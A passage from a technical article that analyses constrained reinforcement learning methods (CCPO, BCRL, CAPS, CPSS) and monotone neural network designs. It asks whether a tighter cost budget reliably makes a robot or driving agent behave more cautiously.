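while keeping the change in the policy at each limit small. An error at one limit counts the same whatever the network does at the next limit, so the training has no preference for errors that preserve the order.

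For example, suppose the calculated distributions have an average speed of 4 at a limit of 20 and 5 at a limit of 25. One network outputs 3.3 and 5.7, and another outputs 4.7 and 4.3. Both are wrong by 0.7 at each limit. If both networks output a bell curve of the same fixed width, they get the same training score, but the second drives faster at the tighter limit.

### Five robot tasks

Yao and colleagues tested CCPO on five simulated tasks. In the Run tasks, a robot earns reward for running fast between two boundaries and incurs cost for crossing them or exceeding a speed limit. In the Circle tasks, it earns reward for moving in a circle that extends beyond a safe region. Agents collected training data at cost limits of 20, 40 and 60. The researchers then tested thirteen limits, from 10 to 70 in steps of five, with 50 episodes for each of five training runs.

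There were two kinds of baseline. One adds the limit to the state as a plain input and trains with a standard algorithm (SAC or DDPG). The other trains a separate policy at each of the three limits (with PPO or TRPO) and mixes the two nearest policies. The table shows the average violation over all thirteen limits.

| Task | CCPO | Plain input, SAC | Plain input, DDPG | Mixing, PPO | Mixing, TRPO |
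|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 0.59 | 5.32 | 2.81 | 3.11 | 4.50 |
| Car-Circle | 1.60 | 12.18 | 14.48 | 9.09 | 7.84 |
| Drone-Circle | 0.32 | 13.24 | 19.62 | 0.45 | 6.55 |
| Drone-Run | 0.23 | 8.66 | 11.33 | 9.46 | 47.97 |
| Ant-Run | 3.13 | 8.47 | 23.69 | 5.16 | 0.22 |

CCPO had the lowest violation on four of the five tasks. The difference was largest on Drone-Run, where the TRPO mixture earned almost the same reward as CCPO but exceeded its limits by an average of 47.97, more than the average limit of 40.

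On Ant-Run, the TRPO mixture had an average violation of 0.22, compared with 3.13 for CCPO, and earned about 5 percent less reward. The mixture did better on this task under the evaluation rule that Yao and colleagues cite, which puts safety first and compares rewards only when both methods meet their limits. On Drone-Circle, the PPO mixture was about as safe as CCPO but earned a reward of 393, compared with 631 for CCPO.

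Most of CCPO's advantage seems to come from the factored critics. To respond correctly to a limit, an agent needs a rough estimate of the constraint cost of its actions at that limit. When Yao and colleagues removed these critics, the average violation rose from 0.32 to 8.67 on Drone-Circle and from 3.13 to 10.66 on Ant-Run, although it hardly changed on Ball-Circle. Removing the second stage's method of training the policy raised it less, to 2.36 on Drone-Circle and 3.51 on Ant-Run.

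Because these are violation scores, they cannot reveal reversals.

### Why mixing policies works on some robots

The mixing baselines combine the policies for two trained limits, $d_1$ and $d_2$, with weights

$$w_1=\frac{d_2-d}{d_2-d_1},\qquad w_2=\frac{d-d_1}{d_2-d_1}.$$

At a limit of 30, the policies for 20 and 40 each get a weight of one half. At a limit of 10, the policy for 20 gets a weight of 1.5 and the policy for 40 gets −0.5. A negative weight makes sense if the mixture applies to the actions themselves, though it cannot be a probability. If the policy for 20 accelerates at 0.5 and the policy for 40 at 0.8, the mixture for 10 accelerates at $1.5\times0.5-0.5\times0.8=0.35$, which is more cautious than either.

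The same arithmetic can be dangerous for steering. Suppose the policy trained at a limit of 20 passes an obstacle on the left, with a steering angle of −1, and the policy trained at 40 passes it on the right, with an angle of +1. At a limit of 30, the average angle is 0, which steers the robot straight into the obstacle. Tightening the limit from 40 to 30 would therefore cause a crash that neither trained policy would have had. At a limit of 10, the angle would be −2, twice as sharp as either policy's turn.

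Yao and colleagues likewise attribute the poor results on drones to complicated dynamics and many action dimensions. Training the TRPO mixture on six limits instead of three helped only somewhat. Its average violation over four tasks fell from 16.72 to 12.49, compared with 0.69 for CCPO trained on three limits, and its violation on Car-Circle rose from 7.84 to 11.90. This comparison left out Ant-Run, the task where the mixture had done best.

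A different kind of mixing avoids the steering problem. The agent could pick one of the two policies at random at the start and follow it for the whole episode. With weights between 0 and 1 as probabilities, its average cost would be

$$\mathbb{E}[C_d]=w_1\,\mathbb{E}[C_{d_1}]+w_2\,\mathbb{E}[C_{d_2}] .$$

If the trained policies comply with their limits, so does the mixture. If no trained policy has a higher average cost than one trained for a looser limit, the mixture's average cost never rises as the limit falls anywhere between the trained limits. This guarantee doesn't depend on how complicated the robot is, but it requires a separate policy for each trained limit and reliable measurements of their costs. It covers only the average, since at a limit of 30 the agent would follow the policy trained for a limit of 40 in half its episodes.

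Episode-level mixing cannot extend below the lowest trained limit, because one weight would have to be negative. If the robot has some way to incur no cost, such as standing still, the developer can add that as a policy for a limit of 0. At a limit of 10, the robot would then stand still in half its episodes and follow the policy for a limit of 20 in the rest.

*Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents CAPS, another approach, for agents that learn from fixed data. CAPS trains one policy to maximize reward, one to minimize cost, and several to balance the two. In each state, every policy suggests an action, and CAPS picks the one with the highest future reward among those that satisfy the cost limit. It never averages two actions, so it can't steer into the obstacle that way.

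If the cost estimates do not depend on the limit, the exchange argument applies to each of these choices, so in a given state the agent never selects an action with a higher estimated cost under a tighter limit, apart from ties. The total cost of an episode can still rise, because the agent may reach different states under the two limits and the estimates may be wrong.

### The limits of 10 and 15

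The results at 10 and 15, the two limits below the trained range, are the most important for a test of tighter budgets. No agent collected data at either limit, but the policy may have trained on them in the second stage, when CCPO calculates action distributions for a whole set of limits and imitates those distributions.

The paper's main text does not list the limits in that set. It uses the same symbol for the set as for the thirteen test limits, which suggests that 10 and 15 were included. If they were, the policy network did not have to extrapolate to these limits, and the test is weak evidence of how it would respond to a limit of 5. The critics had to extrapolate either way, because all the data came from agents running at 20, 40 and 60.

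It is also unclear whether cost kept falling as the limit tightened from 20 to 15 to 10. Yao and colleagues plot the cost at each limit and describe CCPO's performance as having "a smooth relation" with the limit, but a smooth curve can turn upwards. The average violations do not settle the question either. An agent that incurred a cost of 13 at a limit of 10 and 11 at a limit of 15, and complied at every other limit, would have an average violation of $3/13\approx0.23$. This matches CCPO's score on Drone-Run, even though the agent's cost rises when the limit tightens from 15 to 10.

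The separate averages for unseen limits don't let readers reconstruct the results at individual limits either, because they are inconsistent with the overall averages. On Drone-Run, the reported average violation is 0.33 over the ten unseen limits and 0.23 over all thirteen. If both are plain averages, the violations total 3.3 over the ten limits but 3.0 over all thirteen, which is impossible if violations are never negative. Ball-Circle and Drone-Circle have the same inconsistency.

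### What the error bound covers

Yao and colleagues prove a bound on how far CCPO can exceed a limit. They assume that the ideal critics factor as described above and that each entry of $z(d)$ is a polynomial of degree $p$ in the limit, plus random deviations of size $\sigma$. With a chosen level of confidence, the average cost, with later steps discounted, then satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[C_d]-d\ \le\ \frac{u\,B(p)}{N^{\beta(p)}}\sqrt{\sigma^2K_c^2M} .$$

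$N$ is the number of trained limits, $K_c$ is the cap on the entries of $\psi_c$, and $u$ depends on the confidence level. $B$ and $\beta$ are functions of the degree. The bound shrinks as the developer trains on more limits.

The inequality bounds only overshoot. As with the coverage theorem, ruling out a reversal would also require a lower bound on the cost at the looser limit.

The bound also may not apply at 10 and 15. It covers a target interval that the trained limits "divide evenly", and that phrase can be read in two ways. The trained limits of 20, 40 and 60 could be the ends and middle of an interval from 20 to 60, which excludes 10 and 15. They could also be the midpoints of three equal parts of the interval from 10 to 70, which includes every tested limit.

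Even if the wider reading is right, polynomials are a weak basis for predictions below the lowest trained limit. Three points determine a quadratic, but they leave a cubic partly undetermined. Suppose the correct cost at limit $d$ is $0.9d$, and consider the estimate

$$f(d)=0.9d-0.001\,(d-20)(d-40)(d-60).$$

The second term is zero at all three trained limits, so the data can't reveal it. Reversing its sign gives another estimate that fits the data equally well.

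| Limit | 10 | 15 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct cost | 9 | 13.5 | 18 | 27 | 36 | 45 | 54 |
| Estimate $f(d)$ | 24 | 19.1 | 18 | 24 | 36 | 48 | 54 |
| Estimate with sign reversed | −6 | 7.9 | 18 | 30 | 36 | 42 | 54 |

Between 20 and 60, both estimates rise steadily and stay within about 3 of the correct cost. Below 20, the first turns upwards and the second falls too fast, eventually becoming negative. A developer who checked the estimates only at 30 and 50 would find small errors and no sign of what happens at 10.

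If $f(d)$ described the agent's actual cost, tightening the limit from 20 to 10 would raise the cost from 18 to 24. In CCPO the polynomial describes a critic, so the effect on behaviour depends on the direction of the error. Overestimating cost at tight limits makes the agent more careful than necessary, while underestimating it is dangerous.

Suppose an agent chooses between a risky action and one that has zero cost. At a limit of 20, the critic correctly estimates that the risky action leads to a cost of 40, so the agent can take it half the time, for an average cost of 20. At a limit of 10, the true cost of the risky action is 36, since the agent would be more careful afterwards, but the critic's estimate has dropped to 15. The agent can now take the risky action two thirds of the time, for an estimated average cost of 10. The actual average is 24, higher than at a limit of 20. Training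 the policy at a limit of 10 would not prevent this, because the policy would learn to imitate a distribution calculated from the wrong estimate.

Running agents at the tight limit would help, because the critic could then learn from the results. A developer who trains in a simulator could include a limit of zero. Budgets can't be negative, so there would be no tighter limit to extrapolate to, though the critic would still have to be accurate at zero.

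## Budget-Conditioned Reachability: allowed actions that only shrink

CCPO can fail below its trained limits because its cost critic takes the limit as an input and has to extrapolate. Budget-Conditioned Reachability RL (BCRL), which Brahmanage and Kumar published in June 2026, uses a cost critic that never receives the limit. It estimates one number for each action in each state, and the agent may take the action only if that number is within its remaining budget. Lowering the budget can therefore remove allowed actions but never add any. This is true at every budget, including budgets far below any used in training, even when the critic's estimates are wrong. Whether the agent also becomes more cautious depends on how it chooses among the remaining actions.

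### The allowed set

Let $Q_C^*(s,a)$ be the lowest average future cost that any policy can achieve after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $V_C^*(s)$ be the lowest value of $Q_C^*(s,a)$ over all actions. With a remaining budget of $\delta$, the allowed set is

$$A(s,\delta)=\{a:\ Q_C^*(s,a)\le\delta\}.$$

Suppose a car behind a lorry can stay there, overtake when the road clears, or overtake at once, and the least future costs of these actions are 0, 4 and 12 respectively. With a budget of 15 it may choose any of the three, with a budget of 5 only the first two, and with a budget of 2 only the first.

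The method extends reachability analysis, a technique from control theory that finds the states from which a system can stay safe forever. Earlier reachability methods dealt mostly with conditions that must never be broken. BCRL instead checks whether the agent can still finish within a budget.

### Updating the budget after each step

In a deterministic problem, the agent subtracts what it has just spent:

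$$\delta'=\frac{\delta-c(s,a)}{\gamma}.$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, 0.99 in the experiments, appears because a cost counts for slightly less if it comes one step later. Since $Q_C^*(s,a)=c(s,a)+\gamma V_C^*(s')$, any allowed action leads to a state $s'$ with $V_C^*(s')\le\delta'$, so there is always another allowed action. Brahmanage and Kumar prove that an agent that takes only allowed actions stays within its limit. They also prove that every deterministic policy that stays within the limit takes only allowed actions, so the filter excludes none of these policies.

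Subtraction can fail when the environment is random. Suppose an action costs 1 and then leads, with equal chance, to one of two states whose least future costs are 0 and 10. Its $Q_C^*$ is 6 (ignoring discounting), so it fits a budget of 8. Subtracting the cost leaves a budget of 7 in either state, but no action in the second state fits that budget because the least future cost there is 10.

For random environments, BCRL uses a different update:

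$$\delta'=V_C^*(s')+\frac{\delta-Q_C^*(s,a)}{\gamma}.$$

The agent's new budget is the least cost achievable from where it lands, plus whatever it had to spare. In the example it had 2 to spare, so its new budget is 2 on the good road and 12 on the bad one, which still averages 7. The starting budget is set the same way. If half of all trips start in light traffic with a least cost of 2 and half in heavy traffic with a least cost of 8, a limit of 7 becomes a budget of 4 in light traffic and 10 in heavy.

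With this update, any agent that takes only allowed actions has an average future cost of at most $\delta$ from every state it reaches, provided the limit is achievable. The guarantee covers only the average, so the cost of a single episode can far exceed the limit.

The converse no longer holds, so the filter also rules out some policies that would comply. The update gives every next state the same spare budget, whereas the exact method of Boutilier and Lu gives more to the states where extra budget adds the most reward. The filter also checks each action separately. With a budget of 20, an exact solver could choose with equal probability between an action that costs 40 and one that costs nothing, but BCRL never allows the action that costs 40.

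### Nesting and the choice of action

Let $\hat Q(s,a)$ be any cost critic, accurate or not, and let $\delta_1<\delta_2$ be two budgets. If $\hat Q(s,a)\le\delta_1$, then $\hat Q(s,a)\le\delta_2$, so every action allowed at the tighter budget is also allowed at the looser one. No network takes the budget as an input, so none has to extrapolate to new budgets. A critic that does take the limit as an input, like CCPO's, can break this guarantee. If it estimated an action's cost at 12 for a limit of 15 and at 25 for a limit of 20, only the agent with the tighter limit could take that action.

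Nested sets alone do not determine the order of the chosen actions. Suppose, however, that the agent ranks all actions by a score that ignores the budget, breaks ties by a fixed list, and takes the highest-ranked allowed action. Let $a_1$ be its choice at $\delta_1$ and $a_2$ its choice at $\delta_2$. Then $\hat Q(s,a_1)\le\hat Q(s,a_2)$:

1. If $a_2$ is allowed at $\delta_1$, it is still the highest-ranked action in the smaller set, so $a_1=a_2$.
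2. If $a_2$ is not allowed at $\delta_1$, then $\hat Q(s,a_2)>\delta_1$.
3. Since $a_1$ is allowed at $\delta_1$, $\hat Q(s,a_1)\le\delta_1<\hat Q(s,a_2)$.

The order also holds on average for an agent that draws actions from a fixed distribution until it draws an allowed one. If three actions have estimated costs of 5, 15 and 30 and probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the agent's average estimated cost is 13 at a budget of 30, 8.75 at 20 and 5 at 10.

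Brahmanage and Kumar extend BCRL to several kinds of cost, each with its own critic and budget. The sets of allowed actions stay nested when an operator lowers all the budgets together, but the chosen action can become less cautious on one of the costs. For example, an action may be ruled out because it uses too much battery, and its replacement may have a higher collision cost that still fits the lower collision budget.

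### When no action fits the budget

If the budget is below every action's estimated cost in a state, the allowed set is empty and the agent needs another rule. In the version of BCRL for problems with a known model, the agent then takes the action with the lowest estimated cost.

This fallback preserves the order. If the set is empty at $\delta_1$, the agent takes the action with the lowest estimate, which cannot exceed the estimate of the action it would choose at $\delta_2$. If the set is empty at $\delta_2$, nesting makes it empty at $\delta_1$ too, and the agent takes the same action at both. When the agent uses the fallback, it exceeds its limit by the smallest amount possible according to the critic's estimates.

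Other fallbacks can make the agent less cautious as the budget tightens. If the agent may act without a filter whenever the set of allowed actions is empty, a budget slightly below the lowest estimated cost removes every restriction. A fixed emergency manoeuvre, such as braking hard, carries the same risk unless it has the lowest estimated cost in every state where the agent might use it.

### A score that depends on the budget

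BCRL itself adds the budget to the state and learns how much future reward each action brings given the remaining budget. The score it uses to rank actions can therefore change when the budget does, so step 1 of the proof fails.

This can raise the average cost, even if the critic and the scores are exact. Suppose a delivery robot can take a small job that always costs 6 and earns 10. It can instead drive to a depot at no cost, where it finds a large job half the time. The large job costs 10 and earns 100, and the robot may decline it.

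| | Budget 10 | Budget 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Score that accounts for the budget: choice | depot | small job |
| Average cost | 5 | 6 |
| Average reward | 50 | 10 |
| Score that ignores the budget: choice | depot | depot |
| Average cost | 5 | 0 |
| Average reward | 50 | 0 |

With a budget of 10, the robot goes to the depot and accepts the large job if there is one. With a budget of 6, it could not accept that job, so going to the depot gains it nothing and it takes the small job instead. Tightening the budget therefore raises its average cost from 5 to 6. An exact solver would go to the depot at both budgets, since the average cost of 5 is within the budget of 6. BCRL's filter excludes this policy even though it complies with the budget, and the exchange argument for exact optima requires the policy to be available.

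A robot that always scored the depot at 50 would keep the right order, but with a budget of 6 it would drive to the depot, decline the job and earn nothing. Ignoring the budget in the score guarantees the order but can lose reward, because the robot picks actions whose benefits it will not have enough budget left to collect.

In a deterministic problem, BCRL has no such reversals if it is solved exactly and ties go to the policy that uses less of the budget. The exchange argument applies here because the filter doesn't exclude any compliant deterministic policy.

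### From estimated cost to actual cost

Ordering the estimates is useful only if they reflect actual costs. Suppose the critic estimates the cost of action A at 5 and of action B at 15, but the actual costs are 30 and 10, and B has the higher score. At a budget of 20, the agent takes B and incurs a cost of 10. At a budget of 10, it may take only A and incurs a cost of 30. Tightening the budget has tripled the actual cost, even though the sets are nested and the estimates are in order.

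A correct estimate can also be misleading, because $Q_C^*$ measures the cost if the agent minimizes cost from the next step on. In practice the agent keeps pursuing reward with its remaining budget, so its actual cost is usually higher than the estimate.

With an exact critic, this second problem does not matter for an agent whose score ignores the budget. Its average cost over whole episodes is also in order for every pair of budgets. The argument combines the nesting with the BCRL theorem. It compares runs of the agent at two budgets with the same random outcomes, so that the same action in the same state has the same result. While the two runs choose the same actions, they pass through the same states and incur the same costs, so the run with the tighter budget has less budget left.

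Now take the first state $s$ where their choices differ, with remaining budgets $\delta_1<\delta_2$. The looser run's action $a_2$ is not allowed at $\delta_1$, so even the most careful behaviour afterwards would cost more than $\delta_1$ on average. The theorem keeps the tighter run's average at or below $\delta_1$. Writing $\bar C_1$ and $\bar C_2$ for the average costs still to come,

$$\bar C_1\le\delta_1<Q_C^*(s,a_2)\le\bar C_2 .$$

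If no action fits $\delta_1$, the fallback gives the tighter run the lowest achievable cost, so the order holds there as well.

This result covers one of the three meanings of "more cautious", the average cost of an episode, and it applies even to budgets that no training run used. But it requires an exact critic both to keep the tighter run within $\delta_1$ and to keep the looser run above it, and a learned critic guarantees neither.

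### How BCRL trains its network

For large problems, BCRL learns from a fixed dataset. It first trains the cost critic without using rewards. Then, for each recorded step, it draws a random budget between the critic's estimate for the recorded action and a maximum. A policy network takes the state and this budget as input and learns to imitate the recorded actions, with more weight on those that bring more reward than usual.

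The network is therefore never trained on an action paired with a budget below that action's estimated cost. Without the extra weight on reward, it would learn a fixed distribution restricted to the allowed actions, which would grow more cautious as the budget tightens. But the weights depend on the budget, so they can make the policy less cautious at a tighter budget.

Brahmanage and Kumar found that they needed no further penalties to keep the network within the allowed set, so in use the agent carries out the network's actions without first comparing them with the critic's estimates. This means that neither the nesting nor the fallback is guaranteed. A developer could restore both guarantees by having the critic check a fixed list of candidate actions at each step.

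The benchmark tests also replace the theoretical updates with a rule for episodes of fixed length. With $H$ steps in the episode, limit $d$ and $c$ already spent after $t$ steps, the network receives

$$\delta=\frac{d-c}{H-t}\cdot\frac{1-\gamma^{H-t}}{1-\gamma}.$$

This spreads the remaining budget evenly over the remaining steps and discounts the result. At the start of a 1,000-step episode, a limit of 20 becomes an input of about 2. If the cost per step is at most 1, the largest budget used in training is 100. For an action with an estimated cost of 0, only about 2 percent of the budgets drawn in training would be 2 or less. It would be easy to draw more of these tight budgets.

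The filter also has little effect at loose budgets. On the robot task CarPush1 and one of the driving tasks, 99 percent of recorded actions fit a budget of 5, compared with 65 percent on AntCircle. When nearly every action fits the budget, changing it affects behaviour almost entirely through the reward scores, which nesting does not control.

### Results in a grid, on a benchmark and at sea

Brahmanage and Kumar tested the version with the strict filter and the fallback on a small grid, where a linear programme could compute the best policy. The agent loses one point per step until it reaches its goal, and each move goes in the intended direction with probability $p$ and otherwise in one of the other three. At both budgets tested, BCRL stayed within the limit whenever any policy could. Its reward was slightly lower than the best policy's when moves were unreliable, and the gap closed as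 $p$ rose.

The trained network kept its average ratio of cost to limit below 1 on all 38 tasks of the DSRL benchmark. CAPS, the policy-switching method, did so on 34 of them.

| Simulator | BCRL reward | BCRL cost ÷ limit | CAPS reward | CAPS cost ÷ limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGym | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| BulletSafetyGym | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| MetaDrive | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.54 |

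BCRL's advantage in reward is large only in the driving simulator, MetaDrive. Brahmanage and Kumar used the deterministic budget update there, which gave a reward of 0.69, compared with 0.48 for the random update.

The perfect record depends on the settings. One setting controls how close the critic's estimates lie to the lowest costs in the data. Increasing it raises the estimates, which shrinks the allowed sets much as a tighter budget would. On six of eight tasks, the actual cost fell steadily as this setting rose from 0.2 to 0.4. On BallRun, however, the smaller allowed sets led to a much higher actual cost, which rose from 0.07 times the limit to 3.09 and then 3.79 times.

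The quality of the critic also matters. Brahmanage and Kumar stopped its training early and describe the effect on violations as minor, but on CarCircle2 the cost was 3.36 times the limit with half of the training and 0.53 times with all of it. On CarGoal1 it fell only from 0.49 to 0.39 times the limit.

The third test used a simulator built from two years of ship-tracking records covering about 125,000 trips in the Singapore Strait. The agent steers one vessel while the others repeat their historical paths. It earns a reward of 100 for reaching its destination and uses 1 unit of its budget for each step within 555 metres of another ship. In the most crowded fifth of the scenarios, human captains spent 30 percent of the time that close. BCRL spent 26 percent and reached its destination in 88 percent of episodes. CAPS spent 23 percent but reached its destination in only 73 percent of episodes.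 Two other budget-conditioned methods spent 17 and 11 percent, but the first reached its destination in 23 percent of episodes and the second in none.

Brahmanage and Kumar write that "a smaller budget implies a more conservative policy", but their benchmark and ship experiments do not test this. They average the benchmark results over three limits and do not compare budgets in the ship results.

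### CAPS keeps the nesting, but its estimates can be wrong

CAPS fits the conditions of the selection proof better than BCRL does, because neither the actions its policies suggest in a given state nor the reward estimates it uses to choose among them depend on the limit $\kappa$. A suggested action $a$ passes its filter if

$$Q^c_t(s,a)+c_{<t}\le\kappa ,$$

where $c_{<t}$ is the cost so far and $Q^c_t$ estimates the least cost still to come. If no suggestion passes, CAPS takes the one with the lowest estimated cost. It therefore inherits the nesting, the selection order and the order-preserving fallback.

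In a deterministic problem with an exact critic, the argument for whole episodes also applies to CAPS. In a random problem, CAPS subtracts costs from its budget and can overshoot. *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* bounds the overshoot by $T\varepsilon$ for an episode of $T$ steps, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference in minimum future cost between states that the same action can lead to. The same bound applies to any reversal, so with 200 steps and $\varepsilon=0.1$, a tighter limit could raise the average cost by at most 20.

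The paper also reports results for each limit separately, so we can check whether costs fall as limits tighten. The limits were 10, 30 and 60 on the SafetyGym tasks and 5, 15 and 30 on the others. Multiplying each reported ratio by its limit gives the actual cost. On 36 of 38 tasks, CAPS incurred a lower cost at the tightest limit than at the loosest. The exceptions were DroneRun and a task where the two costs were nearly tied at about 3.3.

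| DroneRun | Limit 5 | Limit 15 | Limit 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAPS, average cost | 60.3 | 59.9 | 13.5 |
| CDT, average cost | 2.7 | 7.4 | 39.6 |

Tightening the limit from 30 to 15 more than quadrupled the cost CAPS incurred, probably because its policies did not behave as intended. On this task, the policy trained to minimize cost incurred an average of 71.9 when it acted alone, compared with 31.6 for the policy trained to maximize reward. CAPS probably followed the cost-trained policy more often at tight limits. Even if the estimated cost of its choices always fell as the limit tightened, the actual cost could have risen.

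CDT, which has no filter, had a lower cost at the tightest limit than at the loosest on 35 of the 38 tasks. It was probably helped by the requested reward, which also fell with the limit. On this evidence, nested sets gave CAPS no clear advantage in the order of actual costs, although a sixfold change in the limit is an easy test. CAPS had several smaller reversals between neighbouring limits. On PointButton1, for example, its cost was 10.5 at a limit of 30 and 13.6 at a limit of 10, but a difference this small could be due to chance.

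CAPS stayed within its limits more often than CDT. At the tightest limits, CAPS complied on 18 tasks and CDT on 11. At the loosest, CAPS complied on 33. CAPS nearly always became more cautious as the limit fell, but often not cautious enough to comply.

### CPSS limits each step

A shield is a program that checks each action just before an agent carries it out and replaces unsafe ones. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, presents one called the Constraint Projection Safety Shield (CPSS), which works with any trained agent. It divides the remaining budget by the remaining time. If $B$ is the budget and $C_t$ the cost so far, the agent's proposed action passes only if its immediate cost is at most

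$$\tau_t=\frac{B-C_t}{T-t}\,g_t .$$

The factor $g_t$ is at most 1 and falls when traffic is dense or changing quickly. An action that fails the test is replaced by the one with the lowest predicted risk.

In CPSS too, a smaller budget never allows new actions, because it lowers the threshold in any given state. The agent's proposal doesn't depend on the budget, and the action that replaces a rejected proposal has the lowest risk, so a smaller budget also never raises the immediate cost of the chosen action, provided that predicted risk and cost agree. But CPSS applies the threshold to the cost of a single step, which is a poor guide to the cost of an episode.

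Suppose a car is in a lane that ends in three steps. Merging now costs 3 and nothing afterwards. Staying in the lane costs nothing for two steps and then 5, when the car has to force its way in. With a budget of 12 and $g_t=1$, the threshold is 4, so the car merges. With a budget of 6, the threshold is 2 and the shield blocks the merge. The car waits until the last step, when the threshold has risen to 6, and forces its way in. It stays within its budget, but halving the budget has raised the cost from 3 to 5. A BCRL critic would estimate 3 for merging and 5 for waiting, so a budget of 4 would allow only merging.

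Tomashevskiy proves that the total cost stays within the budget if some action always meets the threshold and the thresholds add up to no more than the budget. The second condition often fails because unspent budget raises later thresholds. For example, a car with a budget of 6 that spent nothing for three steps would have thresholds of 2, 3 and 6, which add up to 11. The result holds without this condition, though, because no step can cost more than the remaining budget. The first condition is harder to ensure, because a car may reach a position where every action is too risky, and a shield that checks only one step ahead does nothing to prevent this.

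In four driving simulations, each with four levels of changing traffic, the agent's average collision rate was 0.0069 with CPSS and 0.0822 without a shield. The underlying results for the merging task appear to contain an error, because the unshielded agent's collision rates in changing traffic (0.1231, 0.1992 and 0.0254) have nearly the same digits as its minimum distances (12.31, 19.92 and 25.41). The experiments do not compare different budgets, so they do not test whether a tighter budget makes CPSS safer.

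## Monotone networks: building the ordering into the policy

An action filter such as BCRL's limits which actions a policy may take, but the network that chooses among them can still respond to the budget in any way. A developer can instead restrict the network itself. Let $f(s,b)$ be a number that the network computes from the state $s$ and the budget $b$, such as a car's speed. The network is partially monotone if, in every state,

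$$f(s,b_1)\le f(s,b_2)\quad\text{whenever } b_1\le b_2 ,$$

while $f$ may depend on the state in any way. The designs below have this property for every setting of their weights, so no amount of bad training can break it. A penalty on reversals, like the one in Q-Align DT, is weaker. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, point out that such penalties usually apply at points in the dataset and so enforce the order only where there are data.

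### Non-negative weights along the budget's path

Each layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants and applies a fixed function called an activation. Suppose the budget enters as $z_0=b$ and each layer computes

$$z_{\ell+1}=\sigma\big(W_\ell z_\ell+u_\ell(s)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the activation and $u_\ell(s)$ comes from an ordinary network that receives only the state. The output never falls as the budget rises if all the weights in $W_\ell$ are non-negative and $\sigma$ never decreases. *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026) proves this layer by layer for a network with one input. If a layer's inputs are no lower at the larger budget, then non-negative weights, added constants and a non-decreasing activation all keep its outputs no lower. The state doesn't disturb the argument, because it is the same at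 both budgets and $u_\ell(s)$ acts as a constant. To keep the weights non-negative, the developer can train unrestricted numbers and use their squares as weights.

The most common activation is $\text{ReLU}(x)=\max(0,x)$. A small partially monotone network built from it is

$$f(s,b)=h(s)+0.5\,\text{ReLU}(b-2)+0.2\,\text{ReLU}(b-6),$$

where $h$ can be any network. At budgets of 1, 4 and 10, the output is $h$, $h+1$ and $h+4.8$. An extra unit of budget adds nothing below 2, adds 0.5 between 2 and 6, and adds 0.7 above 6.

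In such a network, the slope never falls as the budget grows, because ReLU is convex and, as Sartor and colleagues note, non-negative weights preserve convexity from layer to layer. The network therefore can't represent a speed that rises quickly at tight budgets and then levels off. Suppose the right speeds are 0, 8 and 10 at budgets of 0, 5 and 10. A convex curve at 5 can be no higher than the average of its values at 0 and 10, so any convex fit misses at least one of the three speeds by 1.5 or more, however large the network is. With several budgets, the restriction is even tighter. *On the Depth of Monotone ReLU Neural Networks and ICNNs* (2025) proves that these networks cannot even approximate the larger of two inputs, although that function is convex.

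An older remedy is an activation that levels off at both ends, such as the S-shaped sigmoid. Sigmoids are nearly flat over most of their range, which slows training because training uses the slope to adjust the weights. A network of bounded activations also has a bounded output, so it can't continue a trend beyond the data.

Sartor and colleagues keep ReLU but add its mirror image, $-\text{ReLU}(-x)$, which also never decreases but is flat on the right instead of the left. For example, $-0.5\,\text{ReLU}(6-b)$ rises by 0.5 per unit of budget up to 6 and then stops. They prove that four layers that alternate between the two shapes can match any non-decreasing function at any finite set of points. In the version they recommend, the sign of each weight selects the shape:

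$$W^{+}\sigma(x)+W^{-}\sigma(-x)+c .$$

Here $W^{+}$ holds the positive weights and $W^{-}$ the negative ones. When $x$ rises, $\sigma(x)$ rises and $\sigma(-x)$ falls, but $\sigma(-x)$ is multiplied by negative weights, so the sum still rises. Training can give the weights any sign, and standard initialization works.

The theorem covers functions that are monotone in every input, but a policy's output should be able to depend on the state in any way. A developer can allow this by feeding the network $s$, $-s$ and $b$. When two states differ, any entry that is higher in $s$ is lower in $-s$, so monotonicity constrains only how outputs for the same state compare across budgets. The theorem then implies that the network can match any finite table of speeds that, within each state, never fall as the budget rises.

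### Minima, maxima and look-up tables

A min-max network uses only straight-line pieces:

$$f(s,b)=\min_{k}\,\max_{j}\,\big(w_{kj}\,b+v_{kj}\cdot s+c_{kj}\big),\qquad w_{kj}\ge 0 .$$

Every piece is non-decreasing in the budget, so any maximum or minimum of the pieces is too. The state weights $v_{kj}$ can have any sign. In one state the network might reduce to $\min\{\max(1,\,b-1),\ 4+0.1b\}$, which is flat up to a budget of 2, then steep, then nearly flat. Its values at budgets of 0, 4 and 10 are 1, 3 and 5. *Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (Mikulincer and Reichman, 2022) cites a proof that such networks can approximate every monotone function on inputs between 0 and 1.

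Training them is harder. In this example, the output at a budget of 4 depends only on the piece $b-1$, so training at that budget changes no other piece. According to *Advances in the training, pruning and enforcement of shape constraints* (2020), the pieces that grow early then dominate and the rest stop learning. The paper replaces the minimum and maximum with smooth versions, so that every piece contributes a little. In its tests on noisy monotone data, the smoothed network had the lowest error at every noise level. *Monotone Optimisation with Learned Projections* (2026) smooths the minimum and maximum with power means, a family of averages that approach one or the other as an exponent grows in magnitude. A power mean never falls when one of its inputs rises, so the smoothing preserves the ordering.

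*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) presents a recent variant called the Max-Monotone Network. It computes several maxima, passes each through its own one-input monotone network and takes the smallest result. Alavi et al. prove that it can approximate any continuous monotone function with bounded slopes on inputs between 0 and 1.

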